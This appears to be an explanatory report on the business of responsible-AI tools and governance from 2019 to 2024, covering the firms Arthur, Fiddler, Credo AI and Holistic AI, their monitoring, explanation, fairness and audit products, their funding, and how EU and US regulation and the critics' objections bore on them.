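# The business of responsible AI tools and governance, 2019 to 2024

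## The firms, what they sold and who funded them

Responsible AI is the industry's name for efforts to make AI systems fair, explainable, safe and lawful. From about 2019 a group of startups began to sell it as a product. Their first customers already used machine-learning models, which are programs that find patterns in past cases and use them to score new ones, for example to predict how likely an applicant is to default on a loan or to identify which patients need a follow-up call. The startups offered software for monitoring these models, estimating why a model gave a particular score, and checking whether its scores treat groups of people differently. Some also sold audits, or software for keeping records that a regulator might ask to see. Arthur, Fiddler AI, Credo AI and Holistic AI are four of the best-known firms, and together their products cover most of the kinds of product on sale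 in this period.

### How Arthur began

Liz O'Sullivan joined Clarifai, a New York company that makes image-recognition software, in early 2017. Clarifai worked on Project Maven, a US Defense Department program that used image recognition to help military analysts sort images and pick out targets for drones. In January 2019 O'Sullivan wrote to the chief executive, Matt Zeiler, asking him to sign a public pledge against weapons that choose and attack targets without a human approving each kill. According to her account in the ACLU's *I Quit My Job to Protest My Company's Work* (2019), Zeiler told a company-wide meeting that he was willing to sell such technology to the government, and she quit. UNC Alumni's *Sounding an Alarm About AI* reports that Zeiler defended his position by saying Clarifai would build no missiles itself. He expected its technology to reach autonomous weapons through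 partners, and argued that better accuracy could save soldiers' and civilians' lives.

Two of the dangers in O'Sullivan's essay apply to both armed drones and loan scoring. Face recognition makes mistakes, and often makes more of them on people with darker skin. Even a system's own programmers often cannot tell why it reached a given result.

O'Sullivan went on to found Arthur with Adam Wenchel and others, and Wenchel came to it with a different worry. He had sold a security startup to the bank Capital One in 2015 and then led the bank's AI team, which had about 300 developers. What struck him, he told AlleyWatch, was how many models companies had put to work over twenty years without monitoring them at all. The other founders included John Dickerson, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Maryland, and Keegan Hines. Homebrew, one of Arthur's first investors, counted "community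 activism" among the founding team's strengths, alongside its academic and business experience. (Accounts of the founding date differ. Arthur (2020) gives 2018 in a press release, while the University of Maryland's *Adventures in AI* (2025) gives 2019, which fits better with O'Sullivan's resignation.)

A bank can want monitoring both to prevent discrimination and to avoid losing money on a broken model, but it will pay for monitoring for the second reason alone.

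In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis products misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. When UNC Alumni asked O'Sullivan what Arthur was for, she cited an Amazon hiring algorithm that discriminated against women and a Michigan class action on behalf of 40,000 people whom an automated system had falsely accused of fraud.

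The first buyers came mostly from finance and health care because those industries were heavily regulated, according to MIT Technology Review's *Worried About Your Firm's AI Ethics?* (2021). Banks are the clearest example because the Federal Reserve had told them in 2011 to validate and monitor the models they relied on, so they already had staff doing that work. Other clients followed as research and press coverage grew. Some wanted to be responsible, and others wanted to prepare for future regulation. Arthur's early customers included the health insurer Humana and Truebill, a personal finance company. In the press release for Arthur's 2020 funding round, Truebill's head of data praised the product for catching problems early, cutting downtime and keeping accuracy high, but did not mention fairness. One testimonial is weak evidence of what customers wanted, although Arthur presumably chose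 it to attract more of them.

### Monitoring for drift

Drift is the gap that develops, as the world changes, between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. SiliconANGLE's *Arthur.ai raises $42M to optimize AI applications' accuracy* (2022) names it as a common reason models become less accurate. The pandemic helped firms that sold remedies for drift. Arthur wrote that the pandemic had sent many organisations' models "into a tailspin".

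Monitoring software logs a live model's inputs and outputs, compares their distribution with that of a reference sample, usually the training data, and sends an alert when the difference exceeds a limit.

Credit analysts have long used a simple measure, the population stability index, to compare current applicants with those in the reference data. They sort applicants into bands. For each band, they subtract the reference share from the current share, then multiply the difference by the natural logarithm of the current share divided by the reference share. The index is the sum across all bands. If 20% of the applicants in a lender's training data were self-employed and 40% are now, the self-employed band contributes 0.20 × ln(0.40/0.20), or about 0.14. The other band contributes −0.20 × ln(0.60/0.80), or about 0.06, which brings the index to about 0.20. By a common rule of thumb, anything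 under 0.1 is minor and anything over 0.25 calls for action, so this lender should look into the change.

Such an alert means that the inputs have changed, but not necessarily that the model has become less accurate. To measure accuracy, the lender needs to know who repaid, which can take months or years. Fairness monitoring works similarly, but the software calculates approval or error rates separately for each group. Arthur's product put all this on a dashboard where engineers could trace a fault to its cause, and let them compare versions of a model before choosing one.

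Someone then has to act on the alert. Vanian (2021), in *Why investors are backing this former Facebook manager's 'explainable A.I.' startup*, compares a company that buys these tools with one that buys security software, ignores the warnings and thinks it is safe.

### Explaining a score

Krishna Gade, the former Facebook manager in Vanian's title, founded Fiddler with Amit Paka in 2018. At Facebook, Gade had helped build tools that showed engineers why the News Feed recommended a particular post or advertisement. Fiddler sold other companies tools based on the same idea.

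Vanian's example is a model that predicts whether a borrower will default. Fiddler's tool changes the borrower's salary and other financial details one at a time and records the model's prediction after each change. After enough changes, the log shows which inputs affect the prediction and by how much. The method works on a "black box" because it doesn't require access to the model's inner workings.

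Inputs interact, which makes it difficult to separate their effects. Say a typical applicant has a predicted default risk of 10%. A low salary alone would raise the risk to 20%, heavy debts alone would raise it to 15%, and both together would raise it to 40%. How much of the extra 30 points is due to salary depends on the order of the changes. Changing salary first adds 10 points, but changing it after the debts adds 25. The Shapley value, a standard answer from game theory, averages each input's contribution over every possible order. Salary gets 17.5 points and debt gets 12.5, which add up to the full 30.

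These numbers describe the model and do not establish what causes people to default, so a borrower who reads them as advice may not get the result they expect. Wenchel made a related point to TechCrunch about high blood pressure. It may come from diet or heredity, which call for different treatment, so a score that groups these patients together can mislead.

Gade conceded to Vanian that it was often still hard to explain how an AI system makes its predictions. Anonymising data for privacy makes testing harder. Without information on race, for instance, a company will struggle to find out whether its system performs worse for people of colour than for white people.

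A model can still treat people differently by race after the race column is deleted, because postcode or shopping habits can stand in for race. Without that column, though, testers can't compare the model's results across racial groups. US rules generally stop lenders from asking about race outside mortgage lending, so lenders, who were among the best customers for responsible AI tools, often lacked the data a fairness test needs. They can guess race from surnames and addresses, but wrong guesses make the test less accurate.

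Vanian also asked about Facebook, which still had a disinformation problem despite its technology. Gade, who had built some of Facebook's tools himself, called such troubles "product problems, community problems, and policy problems" and added, "It's beyond technology." He knew that finding out why a post spread did not settle what to do about it. He was talking about social media companies, so the remark shouldn't be read as a judgment on bias testing.

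### Adjusting the outputs

By its 2022 funding round, Arthur had gone beyond measurement and worked on automatic ways to change a model's outputs "so that they meet whatever fairness constraints the customers want to achieve", Wenchel told TechCrunch. A fairness constraint is a rule that the results must satisfy, such as equal approval rates for men and women.

The simplest technique in the research literature is to move the cut-off without changing the model. For example, a lender might approve everyone who scores above 60, which means approving 50 of 100 applicants in group A and 30 of 100 in group B. Group B's impact ratio is its approval rate divided by the highest approval rate of any group, in this case 30/50, or 0.6. If the lender wants equal approval rates, the software lowers group B's cut-off until 50 of its applicants pass and the ratio reaches 1.

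But the customer might choose a different constraint, which requires the lender to approve the same share of people who would repay in each group. Suppose 60 people in group A would repay and the lender approves 45 of them, or 75%. In group B, 40 would repay and the lender approves 24, or 60%. To reach 75% in group B, the lender must lower its cut-off until it approves 30 of those 40. That also lets in a few more people who will default, for perhaps 38 approvals in all. The second constraint now holds exactly, but the impact ratio is 38/50, or 0.76, so the lender is still treating group B unfairly under the first constraint.

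The two answers reflect different ideas of fairness, and neither is a mistake. Mathematicians had shown before Arthur existed that, apart from special cases, several popular definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once when groups differ in their underlying rates. Someone therefore has to choose a definition, and in Wenchel's description the customer, here the lender, does so without the applicants taking part. The choice may also carry legal risk, since a US lender that sets different cut-offs by race to correct for discrimination could itself be breaking discrimination law.

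### Governance platforms and audits

Fiddler and Arthur sold mainly to engineers and data scientists, while Credo AI, which Navrina Singh founded in 2020, sold to the people responsible for compliance. Its software, an AI governance platform, lists an organisation's AI systems, matches them to laws and standards, and stores evidence that the organisation has met each requirement.

A company begins with a register. Credo AI's register covers uses of AI, the models behind them and the vendors that supply them, and the firm also offers a tool for finding "shadow AI", systems that staff have adopted without telling anyone. Each use gets a risk score. The platform then sets out the relevant requirements, whether from the EU AI Act or the voluntary framework of the US standards agency NIST, and sends the case to whoever must approve it. Staff attach test results and other documents along the way.

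A platform like this can store the results of a fairness test without having run the test itself, and its records are only as good as the information people enter. But a company has to know which AI systems it uses before it can test them, and the register lists them.

An algorithmic audit examines a single system against stated criteria. Rumman Chowdhury oversaw audits at the consulting firm Accenture, where auditing one model could take months, partly because data scientists, lawyers and executives did not understand one another. In late 2020 she left to start Parity AI, which promised to shorten the job to a few weeks. According to MIT Technology Review, Parity's software first helped clients decide whether they were auditing for bias or legal compliance, then recommended what to do. O'Sullivan, one of Arthur's founders, later moved from monitoring to audits as Parity's chief executive,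 The Markup reported.

Holistic AI, a London company with roots in University College London, also built its business on audits before adding a governance platform. A typical bias audit splits records of a system's past decisions by group and calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio, as in the lending example. Unlike monitoring, an audit covers a single period, and the system may change the week after. New York City's rules on hiring tools would soon give auditors steady business.

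### The money

Venture capital paid for most of this. The table lists the rounds whose lead investor or purpose is on record. Mozilla Ventures (2026), one of Fiddler's backers, announced the latest round listed.

| Firm | Date | Amount | Lead investor | Stated purpose or pitch | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur | December 2020 | $15 million | Index Ventures | Expand operations; make monitoring and fairness tools available to all organisations | Arthur |
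| Fiddler | June 2021 | $32 million | Insight Partners | Tools that help engineers monitor machine-learning systems | Vanian |
| Arthur | September 2022 | $42 million | Acrew Capital and Greycroft | Hire in AI research, customer success and data science | SiliconANGLE |
| Fiddler | January 2026 | $30 million | RPS Ventures | A "control plane" for AI agents | Mozilla Ventures |

Arthur raised $3.3 million in seed money in 2019. Turck (2022) put Fiddler's total at $45 million, so about $13 million of that came before the 2021 round. An extension of $18.6 million followed. Credo AI raised $12.8 million in 2022 and $21 million in 2024. Holistic AI raised money from Mozilla Ventures in March 2024, in a round of undocumented size.

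These sums are small compared with investment in the industry the firms were supposed to keep in check. Wenchel called Arthur's $42 million round the largest ever for a startup that monitors machine learning. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI worldwide that year at about $92 billion, more than two thousand times as much.

The investors gave mostly commercial reasons. Lux Capital's *Explaining the future with Fiddler Labs* argued that automated decisions were starting to affect company profits directly, as in loan underwriting, and that someone would need to explain them. George Mathew of Insight Partners told Vanian he saw a market in companies outside the technology industry that could not build such tools themselves. Mike Volpi of Index Ventures, announcing the investment in Arthur, said the future of AI was "fairness and better bottom lines".

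Wenchel told TechCrunch that in 2020 investors were calling every five minutes to ask if he was ready. But two years later he had to meet a dozen of them to get several offers. Arthur was still growing. Its staff rose from 17 to 55 between the two rounds, and SiliconANGLE reported that its revenue had more than quadrupled in a year, though the company did not disclose the starting figure.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published an analysis of funding by category, using groupings from the Ethical AI Database, a catalogue of startups in the field. About 77% of the companies in "MLOps, Monitoring, and Explainability" had raised money, as had 78% of those in "Data for AI" and 92% of specialists, which build for a few kinds of customer. The analysis suggests that investors find a specialist's value easier to understand, and it classes Arthur as a generalist. The true shares are probably lower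 in every category, because a catalogue tends to miss startups that closed before anyone noticed them.

The startups also had large competitors. IBM, Microsoft and Google sold similar tools by 2021, and Vanian pointed out that they had more customers and had been selling AI services for longer. Consulting firms such as Accenture and the Big Four accountancies (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) sold advice on AI risk to their existing clients.

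### From fairness to agents

The firms' early products suited models that produce a score, but after 2022 customers increasingly wanted help with language models, which produce text. Arthur built Shield, a "firewall" for language models, and Bench, another tool for working with them. By June 2025 it was giving both away as open-source software, on the theory that everyone gains if more companies get AI working, according to Evil Martians' *Adam Wenchel, founder and CEO at Arthur*. Arthur also changed how it described itself. In its *We've Just Raised Our Series A, and the Journey is Just Beginning*, Wenchel wrote that the founders had set out to make "transparent, equitable, observable AI" a reality. By the 2022 round Arthur called itself "the AI performance company", although it still listed fairness among its features.

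Fiddler changed more. In January 2026 it raised money for software to oversee AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy Fiddler along with Dreadnode, a startup that tests agents by simulating attacks on them. Deutscher (2026), in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, writes that Fiddler accounts for about four-fifths of the price. That would be close to $400 million, or roughly four times the money Fiddler is known to have raised.

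The product CrowdStrike is buying looks rather different from the one Fiddler sold in 2021. Developers use it to test an agent before launch for risks such as malicious code and leaks of training data. Once the agent is running, Fiddler's own models filter dangerous prompts and harmful outputs, adding less than 80 milliseconds to each request. The product still offers explanations, so when an agent breaks a rule, developers can trace the step in its reasoning that went wrong. Deutscher does not mention fairness. A report on a security deal may well leave it out, and Fiddler may still offer fairness tests, but they are evidently no longer the selling point. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode, adding AI observability and testing* (Otto, 2026) presents the purchase as an answer to risks in agents' behaviour that conventional security tools miss. The sale was still pending in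 mid-November, when EconoTimes' *AMD Announces Fiddler AI Collaboration to Monitor Agent Activity* (2026) reported that CrowdStrike planned to rename the software Falcon Observe.

Other startups have also become part of larger companies. Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), a survey of 46 suppliers of AI governance, lists TruEra, which sold monitoring and explanation tools much like Fiddler's, under the data company Snowflake. The survey still lists Arthur, Credo AI and Holistic AI under their own names, alongside IBM, Microsoft and Google. Credo AI has kept closest to its original business. It has added AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, to the rules its customers can track, but its register and approvals work much as before.

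## The case that a market made ethics workable

By 2019 dozens of companies, governments and professional bodies had published AI principles, most of which included fairness, transparency and accountability. Engineers found it hard to apply these principles because they didn't specify which measure of fairness to calculate, on what data and how often, or who had to act on the result. The founders of responsible AI startups and their investors thought a product could fill this gap.

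In *Familiar methods can help to ensure trustworthy AI*, a 2021 article with Philip Treleaven, Holistic AI's founders, Emre Kazim and Adriano Koshiyama, wrote that turning accountability, fairness and transparency into engineering practice was not trivial, and that they expected a new auditing industry to take it on. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Ethics at Unilever*, Thomas Davenport and Randy Bean cite a survey which found that 73% of senior US leaders thought ethical AI guidelines were important, but only 6% had developed any. In their view, guidelines accomplish little on their own. A company also has to record each use of AI, review it against the guidelines, and then approve it, send it back or reject it. Nobody can tell whether a particular system is fair enough until that review.

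Software helps with these later stages. A test written as code works the same way whoever runs it, so a company can compare this month's result with last month's. A register has a field for the name of the person responsible. In Bloomberg's coverage of Credo AI's 2024 funding round, Navrina Singh called AI governance "boring but essential" work. On this view, the boredom is a good sign because it means ordinary staff can do the work on a schedule, without anyone having to resign, as O'Sullivan did at Clarifai.

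Scott Frederick of Sands Capital, which invested in Credo AI, told Bloomberg that no global company could keep up with the number of AI laws alone and that each would need "a governance platform that understands this regulatory lattice". He had a point about cost, because a supplier can read each law once and sell the result to every customer. In mid-2024, an employer that screened applicants with software in New York, Denver and Paris had three new AI laws to read, each with its own definitions and dates.

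Another argument is that checks speed up adoption. Raghunathan (2023), in *The Ethical AI Startup Ecosystem 05*, called governance firms the "brakes" of the industry and argued that a company needs brakes to accelerate safely. The British government wants to develop a market for outside checks on AI as part of its plan to get more businesses using the technology, according to *How assurance helps to support AI adoption* (2025), an article from ICAEW, the accountants' professional body. The argument is plausible, but neither article has figures on whether companies with better checks adopted AI faster.

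Kazim and Koshiyama's favourite comparison was with financial audits. In 2021 they wrote that governments, businesses and society would "eventually" require algorithm audits too. In 2024, they and two co-authors wrote in *Towards algorithm auditing* that such audits were "becoming the norm". They named two laws that required them, New York City's Local Law 144 and the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. They also conceded that an audit gives assurance only about the law or standard the auditor tested against. American companies have their accounts audited because securities law requires it, and auditors can compare one company with another because they all follow common accounting rules. If algorithm audits are to become as normal as financial ones, somebody will have to write and enforce rules for them.

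### The two frameworks

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring. High-risk uses are legal but are subject to strict requirements. These uses include AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, and AI in sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit, education and law enforcement. A lighter tier covers uses such as chatbots and deepfakes, where the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Spam filters and most other software have almost no new duties. General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have separate rules.

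The company that develops a high-risk system, called the provider, has the longest list. It must:

- manage the system's risks for as long as the system is in use
- examine the training data for errors and bias
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs
- give customers instructions, and design the system so that a person can oversee it and stop it
- reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and security.

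Before selling the system, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that it has done all this. For nearly everything in Annex III, the provider does the check itself, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. Biometric systems such as face recognition are the main exception, but even their providers can avoid an outside assessor if they follow official EU standards in full. AI inside a regulated product goes through whatever check the product already needed. According to the Act's preamble, lawmakers limited the role of professional certifiers for an initial period because their experience was in product safety and the risks here were different.

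Self-assessment is good for sellers of governance software, because providers that have to prove their own compliance need somewhere to keep the evidence. When the EU published the final text of the AI Act, Credo AI updated its questionnaire so that customers could see which of their systems the Act covered and which requirements each had to meet.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary guidance for organisations of any size or sector, with no legal force of its own. It has four functions. *Govern* means setting up policies, roles and a culture of managing risk, and it applies throughout. The other three apply to particular systems. *Map* means working out what a system is for and whom it could harm, *measure* means testing and tracking the risks, and *manage* means deciding which risks to deal with first and doing so. One outcome listed under *measure* is that the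 organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results, but the framework sets no pass mark.

Vendors could sell products based on the framework, even though it was voluntary and had no pass marks, because it gave American companies a common checklist at a time when Congress had passed no general AI law. A company that followed it could show a customer or a court that it had taken care.

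### A hiring model on the platform

In *Credo AI Founder Navrina Singh on Responsible AI*, an interview with the venture capital firm Madrona, Singh explained how her platform would handle the case of a company that has built a model to rank job applicants and wants to sell it in the EU. Credo AI turns each law or standard into a "policy pack", which combines measurements to run on the system with steps for staff to follow. The customer then tests the data, the model and its outputs, and the platform turns the results into reports for executives, auditors or regulators.

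| Step | What software can check | What needs human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Register the model | The form names an owner, a purpose and the data used | Whether recruiters will use the ranking as the form describes |
| Classify it as high-risk | Recruitment is in Annex III | Whether the exception for minor, preparatory tasks applies (here it doesn't, because the model profiles people) |
| Match it to requirements | Every duty in the policy pack has a task and a deadline | What counts as adequate human oversight of this model |
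| Test it | Accuracy, selection rates and impact ratios | Which measure to use, and what result is good enough |
| File the evidence | Every document is there, with a date and a signature | Whether the evidence supports the declaration |

If the test data has 400 men and 300 women, and the model shortlists 120 of the men and 66 of the women, the selection rates are 30% and 22%. The women's impact ratio is 0.22/0.30, or about 0.73. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and the company has set the platform to flag anything lower. The AI Act requires providers to look for biases that could lead to discrimination and to take appropriate measures, but it sets no numerical threshold.

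An engineer finds that the model marks down applicants for gaps in employment, which are more common among the women, and removes that input. On the next run the model shortlists 112 men and 72 women, the ratio rises to about 0.86, and the flag disappears. Someone still has to decide whether 0.86 is good enough and whether the test data resemble the people who will apply, and the platform can record who decided and when.

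I find this the best part of the industry's case... 

Without the platform, perhaps nobody would have run the test or put their name on the decision. The weak point is the test data. Singh told Madrona that Credo AI sometimes finds its own, but that customers who come for compliance are "not looking for that independent check", so the platform tests against data they supply.

### What buyers wanted

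Singh gave Madrona three reasons companies bought her product: to apply one set of rules across scattered AI projects, to see all their risks in one place, and to comply with present or future laws. Her best markets were finance, insurance and HR, and HR had joined the list because of new laws. She also saw growing interest from unregulated companies that wanted customers to trust them.

Kazim similarly told AI, Data & Analytics Network, in *The Rise of Algorithmic Auditing*, that an audit examined, among other things, whether an algorithm was "future proof" against coming regulation and whether it could damage the company's reputation. Both accounts of customers come from founders who were selling to them.

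Layla Li, who ran the Dutch startup KOSA AI, told Raghunathan (2022), in *The Ethical AI Startup Ecosystem 03*, that there was "next-to-no demand for ML monitoring alone" in the EU. KOSA sold itself on compliance, although customers often came back for its data-monitoring features. Li's remark deserves more weight than most because founders rarely tell an interviewer that there is little demand for part of their product. Another firm Raghunathan spoke to, 2021.AI, had also moved from monitoring towards compliance. Li expected companies to "flock" to the field once the AI Act compelled them to, as she said they had with the EU's data protection law.

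Credo AI's growth seems to support her claim. The company says it tripled both its revenue and its headcount in the year to July 2024, as the EU was finishing the Act, but it did not publish the revenue it started from. Singh also credited the concurrent boom in generative AI, so the growth can't all be attributed to the law.

Some buyers had reasons other than legal compliance. MindBridge, which sells AI tools to auditors, has Holistic AI assess its algorithms every year. Its chief technology officer, Rachel Kirkham, told an ICAEW panel that some clients lacked the experience to understand what the tools were doing. Her comment supports the trust argument, and it is better evidence than a founder's slogan because it comes from a paying customer.

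### Unilever

The fullest account of a customer is Davenport and Bean's article on Unilever, the consumer goods company. Unilever began with policies. One was that a human should have the final say on any AI decision with a serious effect on someone's life. Another was "We will never blame the system". The committee in charge soon decided that policies weren't enough, and Holistic AI became its formal partner for risk assessment in 2021.

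Anyone at Unilever who wants to use AI fills in a form on Holistic AI's platform, giving the purpose, the owner, the data, the supplier and how autonomous the system will be. The platform scores the risks and automatically tests machine-learning models for bias. Each project gets a red, yellow or green light at three points. At the last point, red means Unilever should not deploy the system, yellow means a named business owner accepts the remaining risks, and green means the system adds no risks. Senior executives from legal, HR and technology make the final decision.

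One project would have used daily selfies to register the attendance of sales staff at cosmetics counters, and later to judge whether their appearance was appropriate. It got a red light. The team then added a person to check flagged photos and take responsibility for what followed, and the project moved up to yellow. A page of principles probably wouldn't have achieved that. But a human checker does little to address the objection that employers shouldn't use software to judge their staff's looks, and the article doesn't mention whether the team kept its plan to do so.

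Only a handful of several hundred projects got a red light, and all of them later reached yellow. That could mean the process fixes problems early, or that it rarely stops a project. Davenport and Bean count the lights that projects received but have no data on how the affected workers or customers fared. *Unilever's AI Success Story* claims a "50% risk reduction", but that figure comes from the seller, Holistic AI.

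Unilever was still using Holistic AI in October 2025. Giles Pavey, Unilever's global director of data science, told the ICAEW conference that the company sorted its tools by their risk to reputation, safety and finances. Fairness wasn't one of these criteria, though Holistic AI still assessed it.

### Waiting for the law

Investors were open about how much they relied on regulation. Mathew (2023) wrote in *Investor POV* that "the era of unregulated enterprise AI is coming to a close" and saw a huge opportunity in helping companies comply. His firm, Insight Partners, owned part of Fiddler.

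In a July 2024 press release, Credo AI named four measures that were driving demand: New York City's Local Law 144, President Biden's executive order on AI, the EU AI Act and Colorado's AI Act. These measures are a fair test of the bet. New York City has enforced its law since July 2023, but President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

The EU postponed the part of its Act that mattered most to these firms. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, explains that the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Act's bans had already taken effect in February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models that August, according to the law firm CMS (2026).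 But the high-risk duties that companies bought platforms to prepare for still do not apply.

The amendment may make the startups' fairness tests more useful to companies that lack the data to run them. It gives companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Colorado went further and repealed its law before it took effect. The 2024 Act would have required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination by high-risk systems and to assess the systems' impact every year. Its replacement, signed on 14 May 2026, drops both duties (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). Companies will still have to tell people about automated decisions and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The new law applies from January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays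 it. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the change partly to the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and partly to the European delay, so that delay also lost the startups some business in Colorado.

The repeal also weakened the NIST framework as a selling point. Under the old Act, following the framework could have helped a company defend itself in court, but GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, advises that companies can no longer use this defence. NIST is now revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The 2023 version lists fairness among the characteristics of a trustworthy system, and it isn't yet clear how the revision will treat fairness.

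Colorado's remaining requirements favour governance platforms over bias tests. Proskauer, a law firm, advises employers to start identifying which of their tools the new law may cover and what notices and records they will need. Employers can do this with a governance platform's register but not with a bias test, and without the annual assessment requirement they have one less reason to buy a test.

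Banks may prove to be the steadiest customers. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the US, has written a framework for its examiners on banks' use of AI, which it calls "super intelligence". The framework covers risk classification, performance monitoring, testing and documentation in areas such as credit decisions and fraud detection. Arthur, Fiddler and Credo AI have sold tools for all four tasks. Bank supervisors were already asking for much of this work in 2011, before any of the three companies existed.

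## The case that the market reduced ethics to compliance

Critics of the responsible AI business object to what AI ethics lost when it became a product, though few deny that the software helps companies test their systems and keep records. They say that vendors sell only what a customer can measure or the law requires, that the tools test systems without making anyone accountable for the results, and that anyone can set up as an auditor. They also point out that vendors have advised the governments whose rules bring them customers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* predicts that AI risk management, on its current path, will multiply technocratic practices that suit large technology companies and their mostly technical experts but do too little to reduce harm.

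### What companies will pay for

O'Sullivan left Clarifai over whether it should sell its technology for weapons at all. Monitoring software like Arthur's could have shown Clarifai how often its system misidentified people in drone footage, but even perfect accuracy would not have settled whether to sell the system.

CDT (2025), a report from the US non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, ranks assessments of AI systems from exploratory to specific. An exploratory assessment starts without a fixed list of harms and can turn up problems nobody expected. A bias audit that calculates impact ratios is about as specific as an assessment gets. The audit is easier to sell because a vendor can write the code once and run it for every customer, while an exploratory assessment takes skilled people a long time for each system.

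The best evidence that companies set aside broader ethical questions comes from inside technology companies. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who did AI ethics work at eight companies. These staff could usually measure a problem, but the product teams decided whether to fix it. One scientist was brought in before a major launch and told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." On another product, the ethics team wanted to block some sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team refused because it considered the feature a selling point.

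Ethics staff had most success when they could present a problem as a legal risk, a flaw in the product or a public relations crisis. Without a legal risk in sight, and with a strong trade-off between fairness and the product's results, one manager said there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today". An engineer who wanted to promote local civic content met resistance because so little content was involved that it wouldn't move the product team's main targets. Some staff complained that their teams had shifted to legal compliance and left too few people for work on explainability and users' control over the product. (Fiddler built a business on explainability, so a topic can lose out inside a company even when somebody sells a tool for it.)

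*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with ethics workers at technology companies. It found that companies rewarded staff for meeting targets such as revenue or monthly users, and that ethics had no accepted equivalent. When one interviewee recommended fairness toolkits to engineers, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer. Several interviewees described cases in which the right solution was to leave AI out of a feature. A fairness score can't lead to that conclusion, because it rates a system on the assumption that the company will use it.

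Both studies looked at staff inside companies, not vendors. They show which arguments persuade a product manager, but not what Arthur or Credo AI left out of their products or whether buying from them narrowed a customer's idea of ethics. An outside vendor might have less influence than an employee because it wants the contract renewed, or more because it doesn't report to the product manager. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so the people with the worst or best stories may be missing.

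Defenders can reply that commercial language often changes only how staff describe the work. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Arthur did something similar when it began calling itself "the AI performance company". This works as long as the fairer system is also the better product, and the manager quoted above described what happens when it isn't.

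A governance platform can at least include a form with the question of whether a project should go ahead. Unilever's process had a red light for this decision, but every project that received one later moved up to yellow.

### Many tests, few consequences

Critics also say the tools cover testing well and accountability poorly. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, collected 390 tools for auditing AI and interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations. They counted anything an auditor might use as a tool, from software to a statement of principles, and sorted the tools by audit stage.

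| Stage | Tools | What they help an auditor do |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | 43 | Find systems that need an audit and the people they might hurt |
| Standards | 184 | Choose principles, fill in checklists and document the system |
| Transparency infrastructure | 12 | Use a company's model or data with its permission |
| Data collection | 42 | Gather evidence independently, for example by scraping a website |
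| Performance analysis | 116 | Measure accuracy and fairness, or explain outputs |
| Audit communication | 2 | Present the results to a wider audience |
| Advocacy | 13 | Campaign for changes after the audit |

Some tools serve more than one stage, and the article's counts vary slightly from place to place. By these counts, tools for setting standards and measuring performance outnumber those for finding harms, communicating results and campaigning by about five to one, though the article gives the ratio as six to one. Only two of the performance tools were specifically for qualitative analysis.

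Commercial incentives probably explain part of the imbalance. The company that runs a system is usually the customer for a fairness test, and it has little reason to buy software that helps a journalist obtain its data or helps rejected applicants organise. Businesses built three-quarters of the tools that give auditors access on a company's terms, but only about a fifth of the tools for collecting evidence independently. One auditor at a civil society group told Ojewale and colleagues, "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data". Independent collection is also risky. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data that users had donated.

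A company that runs the tests may still ignore the results. An ethics worker quoted in *Minimum Viable Ethics* had helped add a fairness metric to the system engineers used to compare versions of a product. "Getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another," the worker said.

The study of tools is weaker evidence against the market than it seems. Nearly 78% of the tools it catalogued were free and open source, so it describes the whole field more than the products startups sold. The largest group of standards tools was statements of principles, most of them written by non-profits, governments and universities. These organisations had no product to sell, yet they still produced far more principles than ways of enforcing them. A count of tools also doesn't measure how much they are used, and one popular program may matter more than many checklists.

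Software can't fill some of the gaps. An auditor who needs data that a company won't share must have a legal right to it, which no vendor can sell. One interviewee argued that whoever designs an audit should give the penalties that follow as much thought as the audit itself. Vendors can reasonably say that this is a job for lawmakers, and that a penalty for discrimination is of little use until somebody has measured the discrimination.

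That reply holds only if the measurements are sound. The most popular performance tool that Ojewale and colleagues found on the code-sharing site GitHub was SHAP, an explanation tool that uses the Shapley values described earlier. They cite researchers who consider Shapley values easy to misuse. The World Privacy Forum's *Risky Analysis* warns that governance tools can create false confidence unless somebody evaluates them.

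### Who counts as an auditor

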